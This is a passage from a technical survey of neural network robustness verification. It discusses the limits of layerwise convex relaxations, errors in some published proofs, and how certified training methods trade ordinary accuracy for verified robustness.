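An inequality linking the input directly to the second hidden layer would rule out the impossible case in the example. Let P_r be the relaxation whose inequalities may span r adjacent layers. In a network of L layers, P_L takes the convex hull of the network's inputs and outputs together, so it is always exact. Mao and colleagues asked whether a smaller r might be enough for exactness, perhaps one that grows with L.

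Theorem 4.2 shows that relaxing any fixed fraction of a network's layers jointly does not bound the error across all networks. For any α below 1 and any T, there is a network with L layers on which a relaxation spanning αL layers (rounded down, but at least one) has an error of at least T.

The proof inserts extra layers between f₁ and f₂ that only copy their inputs. In the example, ReLU layers can copy p and r unchanged because neither is ever negative. The original network has three layers, counting the output. For α = 0.9, the proof's formula gives 40 layers, 37 of them copies. The relaxation can then link any 36 adjacent layers, which is too few to link the input to the layer that computes the absolute values.

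The relaxation still allows an output of 0, as the following assignment shows. Up to the last copy, each value is the midpoint between the network's values at x = (1, 1) and x = (−1, −1), which gives p = r = 1 in every copy. After the last copy, the values are those the network actually computes from p = r = 1, ending in g = 0. Every inequality either goes no further than the copies or starts at the copies or later. Those of the first kind hold for the network's values at both inputs, and therefore for the midpoint of those values. Those of the second kind hold because the later layers compute correctly from a point in the allowed region.

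Every copying neuron is always on, so a verifier that simplifies the network first could merge these neurons into the next layer's weighted sums and recover the original three layers, which P₃ bounds exactly. The theorem concerns a relaxation applied to the network without this simplification.

### Sigmoid and tanh

Mao and colleagues extend the results to every activation function that is not a polynomial, including sigmoid and tanh. Networks with such a function can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set arbitrarily closely, so one can approximate the layer that produced the L. If two sets are within ε of each other, so are their convex hulls. For a small enough ε, the hull of the approximate L therefore still contains a point c at a positive distance from every point the network can reach. The later layers approximate a large multiple of the distance to c, so their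 output is close to 0 at c and large at every reachable point.

The multilayer version needs copies, which sigmoid neurons can only approximate. In the proof, the k-th copy may have an error of at most ε/(2k²), which keeps the total error below ε for any number of copies. But successive copies then differ slightly, and the paper doesn't explain why an optimal relaxation couldn't recover the lost information from those differences. So for these activation functions, the layerwise result seems more secure than the multilayer one.

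### Exact bounds by rewriting the network

The paper also has positive results for P₁. By Theorem 5.1, for every ReLU network f and convex input polytope X, some other network computes the same function on X and has exact P₁ bounds there. The proof keeps f and adds neurons that copy the inputs into every hidden layer. Because the last hidden layer then includes the input, Mao and colleagues conclude that P₁ finds the hull of the whole function.

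This construction doesn't work, as their own Lemma 3.2 shows. Suppose we add copies of x₁ and x₂ next to p and r in the example. The input (1, 1) then gives the hidden values (2, 0, 1, 1), and the input (−1, −1) gives (0, 2, −1, −1). Their midpoint, (1, 1, 0, 0), is in the hull, even though the input (0, 0) actually gives p = r = 0. The later layers still compute g = 0 from this midpoint, so the lower bound stays at 0 instead of rising to 1.

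The theorem is still true, because clipping f to its true range on X with two more ReLUs makes even interval arithmetic exact on X. But this requires already knowing the range, and it gives joint relaxations no advantage over intervals.

A corollary states that every continuous piecewise linear function has a network that P₁ bounds exactly on X. Mao and colleagues contrast this with the theorem of Baader and colleagues that no single network for the maximum of two inputs gets exact bounds from the triangle on every box. The corollary, however, lets the network depend on X. On one fixed box, the triangle can also be exact for the maximum, as the clipped network for the unit square showed.

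Joint relaxations do have an advantage under the stricter requirement. P₁ is exact on every box for any function that a network with one hidden layer can compute. That includes all continuous piecewise linear functions of one input, as Baader and colleagues proved, and the maximum of two inputs. Mao and colleagues extend the latter to d inputs by nesting, with

max(x₁, x₂, x₃) = max(max(x₁, x₂), x₃)

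and so on. Let u be the larger of x₁ and x₂. Since u does not depend on x₃, the pairs (u, x₃) fill a box. A box is convex, so its hull adds no unreachable points, and the next maximum is exact too. This doesn't even require the full strength of P₁. It is enough to relax one ReLU per layer together with all the weighted sums in that layer, and the number of inequalities grows only linearly with d.

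The next table shows which functions have a single ReLU network with exact bounds on every box.

| Functions | Triangle | Best layerwise relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| One input, monotone or convex | yes | yes |
| One input, any | left open | yes |
| Maximum of two or more inputs | no | yes |
| Several inputs, any | no | left open |

The last entry would be "yes" if copying the inputs worked. Without that step, the paper does not prove that one network per function is enough.

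### Splitting the input

By Proposition 5.3, P₁ also becomes exact if the verifier splits the input set into convex polytopes whose images remain convex from layer to layer. Two parts are enough in the example, because the pairs (p, r) form one arm of the L where a ≥ 0 and the other arm where a ≤ 0.

Mao and colleagues compare the number of cases with the number of activation patterns, the combinations of on and off neurons that actually occur on the input set. The example has four, because a can be below −1, between −1 and 0, between 0 and 1, or above 1. Proposition 5.6 claims that for every network and input set,

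cases with a joint relaxation ≤ activation patterns ≤ cases with a single-neuron relaxation.

The first inequality is sound. Within one activation pattern the network is linear, so one case per pattern always suffices.

The second inequality is false for some very simple networks. On [−1, 1], the network ReLU(x) has two activation patterns, but the triangle bounds it exactly without splitting. The example with the L also needs only two cases with triangles, not four. The triangle is guaranteed to be exact only when no neuron is unstable, but the proof wrongly infers from this that the triangle is never exact when some neuron is unstable. In a conference poster, Mao and colleagues make the stronger claim that joint relaxations need strictly fewer subproblems in the worst case for every verification problem. ReLU(x) is a counterexample to this too, since both kinds of relaxation need only one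 case.

Joint relaxations can still reduce the number of cases. The paper's example is again the maximum of d inputs, computed by a nested network with d − 1 unstable neurons and 2^(d−1) activation patterns on the unit box. P₁ needs one case. According to the paper, branch-and-bound with single-neuron relaxations has to go through all 2^(d−1) patterns, because splitting the first neuron leaves two problems that are each a maximum of d − 1 inputs.

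That count depends on splitting the neurons from first to last. Splitting them from last to first takes only d cases. The last neuron compares x_d with the maximum of the other inputs. If it is off, the output is x_d, whose range is [0, 1], and that half needs no more splitting. If it is on, the output is the maximum of the other d − 1 inputs, and the same step applies again. For 20 inputs, the first order produces 524,288 cases and the second produces 20. The poster acknowledges that fewer subproblems do not directly imply a shorter running time, but it claims an exponential advantage in running time for the maximum, which disappears with the second order.

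Mao and colleagues suggest using joint relaxations to bound the subproblems in branch-and-bound. MN-BaB has applied joint inequalities in every subproblem since 2022, and GCP-CROWN and BICCOS also keep cuts that link several neurons throughout the search. Mao and colleagues overlook this when they write that all existing methods use single-neuron relaxations for these bounds, although their appendix cites MN-BaB. MN-BaB's results also give a better idea of the practical benefit than the proposition does, since its joint inequalities reduced the number of subproblems far more than they increased the number of images verified.

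### How universal the barrier is

The single-neuron barrier and the universal convex barrier are different limits, although Mao and colleagues call the first name a "misnomer" and propose replacing it with the second. The barrier of Salman and colleagues is the tightest bound that single-neuron relaxations can give on a particular network, and a verifier passes it by giving a tighter one. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* uses the term in this sense when it describes joint bounds for a few neurons as a way around the barrier. The 2026 theorems are about whether a relaxation is exact on every network. PRIMA can therefore pass the older barrier on many networks and still be inexact on others.

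The barrier is also "universal" only for a restricted class of convex relaxations. The poster's claim that no convex relaxation can be a complete verifier, even with arbitrary computational resources, is too broad, because P_L is a convex relaxation and is exact on every network of L layers. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* gives another exact convex formulation.

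In that 2022 paper, the variables form a matrix with an entry for the product of any two neurons' values, including neurons in different layers. These products make it possible to encode a ReLU without relaxing it, because y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0 hold exactly when y = ReLU(z). The matrix must be completely positive, meaning that it is a sum of matrices vvᵀ in which no entry of v is negative. The set of such matrices is convex but very hard to optimize over, so practical verifiers relax this condition. Zhang and colleagues, whose semidefinite verifier came close to exact answers on small networks, start from this formulation. The theorems therefore show only that a relaxation spanning a fixed number or a fixed fraction of the layers must be inexact on some network.

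They also assume that information flows only forward. Ehlers's tightening procedure breaks this assumption because it uses the negated property to narrow the bounds on earlier neurons. In the example, it proves g > 0.9 by assuming g ≤ 0.9 and relaxing each ReLU with its own triangle. The first round narrows a from [−2, 2] to about [−1.27, 1.27], and the second to about [−1.02, 1.02]. In the third round the LP has no solution, so the property holds. A single forward pass with P₁ proves only a lower bound of 0.

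The NP-hardness of exact verification already implied that every polynomial-time relaxation fails on some network, unless P = NP. The new theorems don't assume P ≠ NP, and they also cover relaxations that would take far too long to compute. But each proof starts with a fixed relaxation and then constructs a network whose later layers reach their minimum exactly at an unreachable point. There is no particular reason to expect training to produce such a network. The hull of a trained layer will usually contain unreachable points too, but they loosen the final bound only if the later layers give more extreme outputs there than at any reachable point.

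The theorems therefore don't predict how large the error is on a typical trained network. The poster still concludes that they discourage giving up speed for more precision than current methods have. That doesn't follow from a worst-case result, and the measurements are mixed. A relaxation tighter than PRIMA could gain little on the DiffAI-trained ConvBig, but far more on the normally trained 5 × 100 network. The theorems don't rule out a relaxation that would verify most of what PRIMA left unverified.

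## Whether training for verifiability removes the problem

The methods described so far try to compute tighter bounds for an already trained network. One can instead train the network so that loose bounds are good enough. Salman and colleagues conceded that the barrier need not matter in that case, and the gaps were small on their LPD networks, which were trained on Wong and Kolter's bound. They also cited a 2018 result by Sven Gowal and colleagues, who trained networks using only interval arithmetic bounds and reached the best verified accuracy of the time.

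Such training can also make a network less accurate on unperturbed inputs. In their measurements, the LPD network trained for ε = 0.1 mislabelled 4.09% of unperturbed digits and the one trained for ε = 0.3 mislabelled 39.22%, compared with 2.05% for an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture.

Salman and colleagues still expected tighter bounds to give better results in every case. In training, they often give worse ones.

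### Training on a relaxed bound

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy. For an image with margins mⱼ over the wrong classes, the loss is

log(1 + Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ)),

which is small when every margin is large. Certified training replaces each margin with the lower bound that a relaxation gives over the whole ball around the image. The result is at least as high as the worst loss in the ball, so reducing it pushes the proven margins up. This can happen because the network becomes more robust or because the relaxation becomes tighter on it.

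Adversarial training instead computes the loss at an input found by an attack such as PGD, which gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The resulting networks usually resist attacks well but are very hard to verify.

### Looser bounds often train better

If one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, it verifies at least as many images on any given network, including the network that is best for the looser one. Training with the tighter relaxation would therefore do at least as well if the optimizer always found the best weights. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) state this as a theorem in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. But when they trained networks by gradient descent with five relaxations, the ranking by results was nearly the reverse of the ranking by tightness.

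| Relaxation | Tightness | Digits, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

The last two columns give the share of test images verified after training, with the same relaxation used for training and verification. Tightness is the area under the curve of images verified, plotted against ε, for one ordinarily trained digit network. hBox keeps the weighted sums exact but replaces each unstable neuron with an interval. CROWN-IBP (R) computes its pre-activation bounds with interval arithmetic and uses CROWN only for the output.

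Intervals verified the highest percentage in five of the six combinations of dataset and architecture. The exception was a fully connected network for clothing images, where CROWN-IBP (R) verified 41.1% and intervals verified 40.4%.

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the loss that make it hard to minimize by gradient descent. One is discontinuity. Take the network 1 + ReLU(x + w), with x in [−1, 1] and a trainable weight w. For any w up to 1, the true minimum is 1, and interval arithmetic gives exactly that bound. CROWN chooses its lower line for y = ReLU(x + w) to minimize the relaxation's area. While w is between −1 and 0, it uses y ≥ 0, which gives the correct bound of 1. Once w is above 0, it uses y ≥ x + w, and the bound becomes w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as w passes 0, although the true minimum stays the same, and the gradient on either side doesn't reflect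 the drop. hBox has similar jumps wherever a neuron becomes stable, while intervals and DeepZ have none.

DeepZ suffers from the other property, which they call sensitivity. If all first-layer weights move a distance δ along the gradient, the interval bounds are piecewise linear in δ. DeepZ's lines have slope u/(u − l), where both u and l depend on δ, and each further layer builds new ratios from the old ones. DeepZ's bound is therefore a ratio of polynomials whose degree can grow by a factor of up to 3M per layer of M neurons. For five layers of weights with 100 neurons each, the upper limit on the degree is about 5 billion. The actual degree may be lower, but plots of the loss show many local optima where gradient descent can get stuck.

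The comparison in the table can't separate these causes, because the relaxations differ in several ways at once. Jovanović and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment in which they deliberately loosened interval arithmetic. Widening every pre-activation interval by 1 on each side lowered the verified share of digits to 80.0%. They then widened the intervals instead by an amount between 0 and 1 that jumps as the weights change. With few jumps, the share was slightly higher, at 81.8%, as expected from tighter bounds. With a thousand times as many jumps, it fell to 57.0%, even though these bounds are also tighter than the ones that gave 80.0%. This is good evidence that discontinuity alone can outweigh the benefit of tighter bounds.

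Jovanović and colleagues tried modifying the tighter relaxations, but none of the modifications did better than intervals. Making CROWN always use y ≥ z, for example, removes the jumps caused by switching between lower bounds but creates new ones where a neuron becomes inactive for every input in the region.

### Smoothing the loss

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, left the relaxations alone and changed the loss. If L(θ) is the loss for weights θ, they minimize its average over random changes to the weights,

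L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + e)], where e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

Averaging the loss over noise smooths out its jumps, making it provably continuous and differentiable under mild conditions. It may also make local minima shallower. If the noise level σ is too low, bad minima remain, but if it is too high, good minima are flattened as well.

The average has no simple formula, so two methods, PGPE and RGS, estimate its gradient. PGPE draws random changes e, computes the loss at θ + e and θ − e, and weights each direction by the difference in loss. It doesn't need the gradient of the bound, but 256 loss evaluations explore only 128 directions, and some runs took more than a week on eight GPUs. RGS averages ordinary gradients at two randomly shifted points and is up to 40 times faster.

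The following table shows the percentage of digits verified at ε = 0.1 on a small convolutional network. MN-BaB was the verifier for every network, so the differences come from training.

| Relaxation used in training | Ordinary gradient | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 91.23 | 87.02 | 90.46 |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76 | 90.23 | 90.71 |
| DeepPoly | 90.04 | 91.53 | 91.88 |

With smoothing, DeepPoly does best and intervals do worst. The PGPE column is not a clean comparison with ordinary gradients, because PGPE started from an adversarially trained network. The RGS column is better evidence, because RGS used the same settings as ordinary training. But the success of RGS doesn't follow from the theorem. The gradient of a step function is zero almost everywhere, so averaging gradients misses the jump, as Balauca and colleagues acknowledge.

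Their results on a larger network also suggest that the paradox is less general than it first seemed. On a CIFAR-10 network with 281,000 weights and ε = 2/255, training with intervals verified 45.36% of images. DeepPoly verified 53.16% without smoothing and 54.91% with RGS, so most of the gain came from the tighter relaxation. Intervals keep their advantage at large perturbations, which Jovanović and colleagues had concentrated on. At ε = 8/255, intervals verified 29.12% on the same architecture, while DeepPoly with RGS verified 25.25%. Starting RGS from the interval-trained network raised the interval result only slightly, to 29.25%. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large perturbations make so many neurons unstable that only the strong regularization of interval training keeps the network verifiable.

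The other limit is computation. On a network with 1.25 million weights, DeepPoly with RGS verified 59.34% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2/255, compared with 56.36% for MTL-IBP, one of the best interval-based methods. But MTL-IBP can also train a network with 17 million weights, on which it verified 63.24%. DeepPoly alone takes too long to compute on a network of that size, and RGS doubles the computation.

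### The price in ordinary accuracy

The best current methods train with loose bounds and verify with tight ones. MTL-IBP minimizes

(1 − α) · (loss at an adversarial example) + α · (loss from interval bounds).

For α below 1, this mixture may be lower than the worst loss in the ball. The results are still sound, because a complete verifier proves them after training. A small α lets the network keep more of its accuracy, and branch-and-bound makes up for the looser bounds.

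Two methods add a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. CC-Dist (De Palma, 2026, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*) trains the new network to reproduce the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. AD-CERT (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*) trains the new network to give the teacher's class probabilities even on adversarial examples. Both methods also include interval bounds in the loss.

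The next table gives the percentage of unperturbed test images each network classifies correctly, followed, for the three certified methods, by the percentage verified.

| Benchmark | Intervals only | CC-Dist | AD-CERT | AD-CERT's teacher | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 81.59 / 64.43 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 88.67 | 90.44 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 73.55 | 90.44 |
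| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 43.86 / 27.61 | 40.06 / 28.19 | 46.78 | 44.93 |

The ordinary network is a ResNet-18 from *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding* (2026), a paper on a different subject. Its architecture differs from that of the networks it is compared with, and it was trained for only 50 passes through the data. Better ordinary networks exist, so the last column understates the accuracy lost by training for verifiability. This is clearest on TinyImageNet, where the adversarially trained teacher is more accurate than this ResNet-18.

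The teacher is a fairer comparison because it differs from the AD-CERT network only in training. The AD-CERT network's ordinary accuracy is lower than the teacher's by about 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, 20 points at ε = 8/255, and 7 points on TinyImageNet. Even the 9-point loss brings only a modest guarantee, because ε = 2/255 lets each colour value change by at most two of its 255 steps.

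In return, the verifier can decide almost every image. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the AD-CERT network resisted a strong set of attacks on 68.39% of images, and α,β-CROWN proved it robust on 65.08%, leaving at most 3.31% undecided. The gap is even smaller for the network trained only on intervals, with 55.99% of images verified and at most 56.10% verifiable. The teacher resisted the same attacks on 72.41% of images, but the verifier could not prove it robust on any of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each.

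Ten images are too few to show that a network is unverifiable. De Palma tested similar teachers on 500 images per benchmark and verified 1.2% of the images on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and none at ε = 8/255, but 17.4% on TinyImageNet. For the network trained with CC-Dist, 32.6% of the same TinyImageNet images were verified. Adversarial training alone can therefore leave a network partly verifiable if the perturbations are small enough.

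Progress has varied greatly with the perturbation radius ε. The newer methods verify about 9 percentage points more images than training on intervals alone at ε = 2/255, but only about half a point more at ε = 8/255, although ordinary accuracy there has improved by 5 to 7 points. SortNet, a network without ReLUs whose design limits how fast its output can change, has the best verified accuracy at ε = 8/255, 40.39%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius.

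Some of the published gains also came from unequal tuning. *CTBENCH* (2024) retrained older and newer methods under the same conditions and found that the newer methods' advantage shrank significantly. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) object to comparing methods by a single pair of ordinary and verified accuracies, because each method can trade one for the other. They searched for the best trade-offs each method can reach and also concluded that recent progress is smaller than reported, especially for large perturbations, and that no method was best everywhere. The same caution applies to comparing CC-Dist with AD-CERT, since one has higher ordinary accuracy on all three benchmarks and the other has higher verified accuracy.

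### Training with joint relaxations

If DeepPoly can train better networks than intervals, a multi-neuron relaxation might do better still. Mao and colleagues proposed training with multi-neuron relaxations in 2026, noting that existing work uses only single-neuron ones, but left the algorithms to future research. De Palma's review of certified training from the same year mentions no attempt to do this.

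Balauca and colleagues came closest to training with joint inequalities. They point out that PGPE could use them because it needs only the value of a bound, not its gradient. The tightest relaxation they tried, however, was α-CROWN, which optimizes the lower line of each ReLU but still treats every neuron separately. On a digit classifier with 1,100 weights, 85.15% of images were verified after PGPE training with α-CROWN, compared with 85.00% after PGPE training with DeepPoly and 82.46% after training with intervals and ordinary gradients. At least on this tiny network, most of the benefit had already come from DeepPoly.

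The theoretical case for joint relaxations is also weaker than Mao and colleagues suggest. It shows that networks with exact joint bounds exist, but not that gradient descent will find them. The approximation theorem guarantees that good networks exist for intervals too, yet interval training falls far short of them.

Computation time is the more immediate obstacle. Balauca and colleagues' ordinary training schedule makes 160 passes through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which requires solving 8 million bounding problems. At the 16 seconds per image that PRIMA needed on a small CIFAR-10 network, one training run would take about four years. A practical method would need much faster joint bounds or have to use them on only a small part of the training data.
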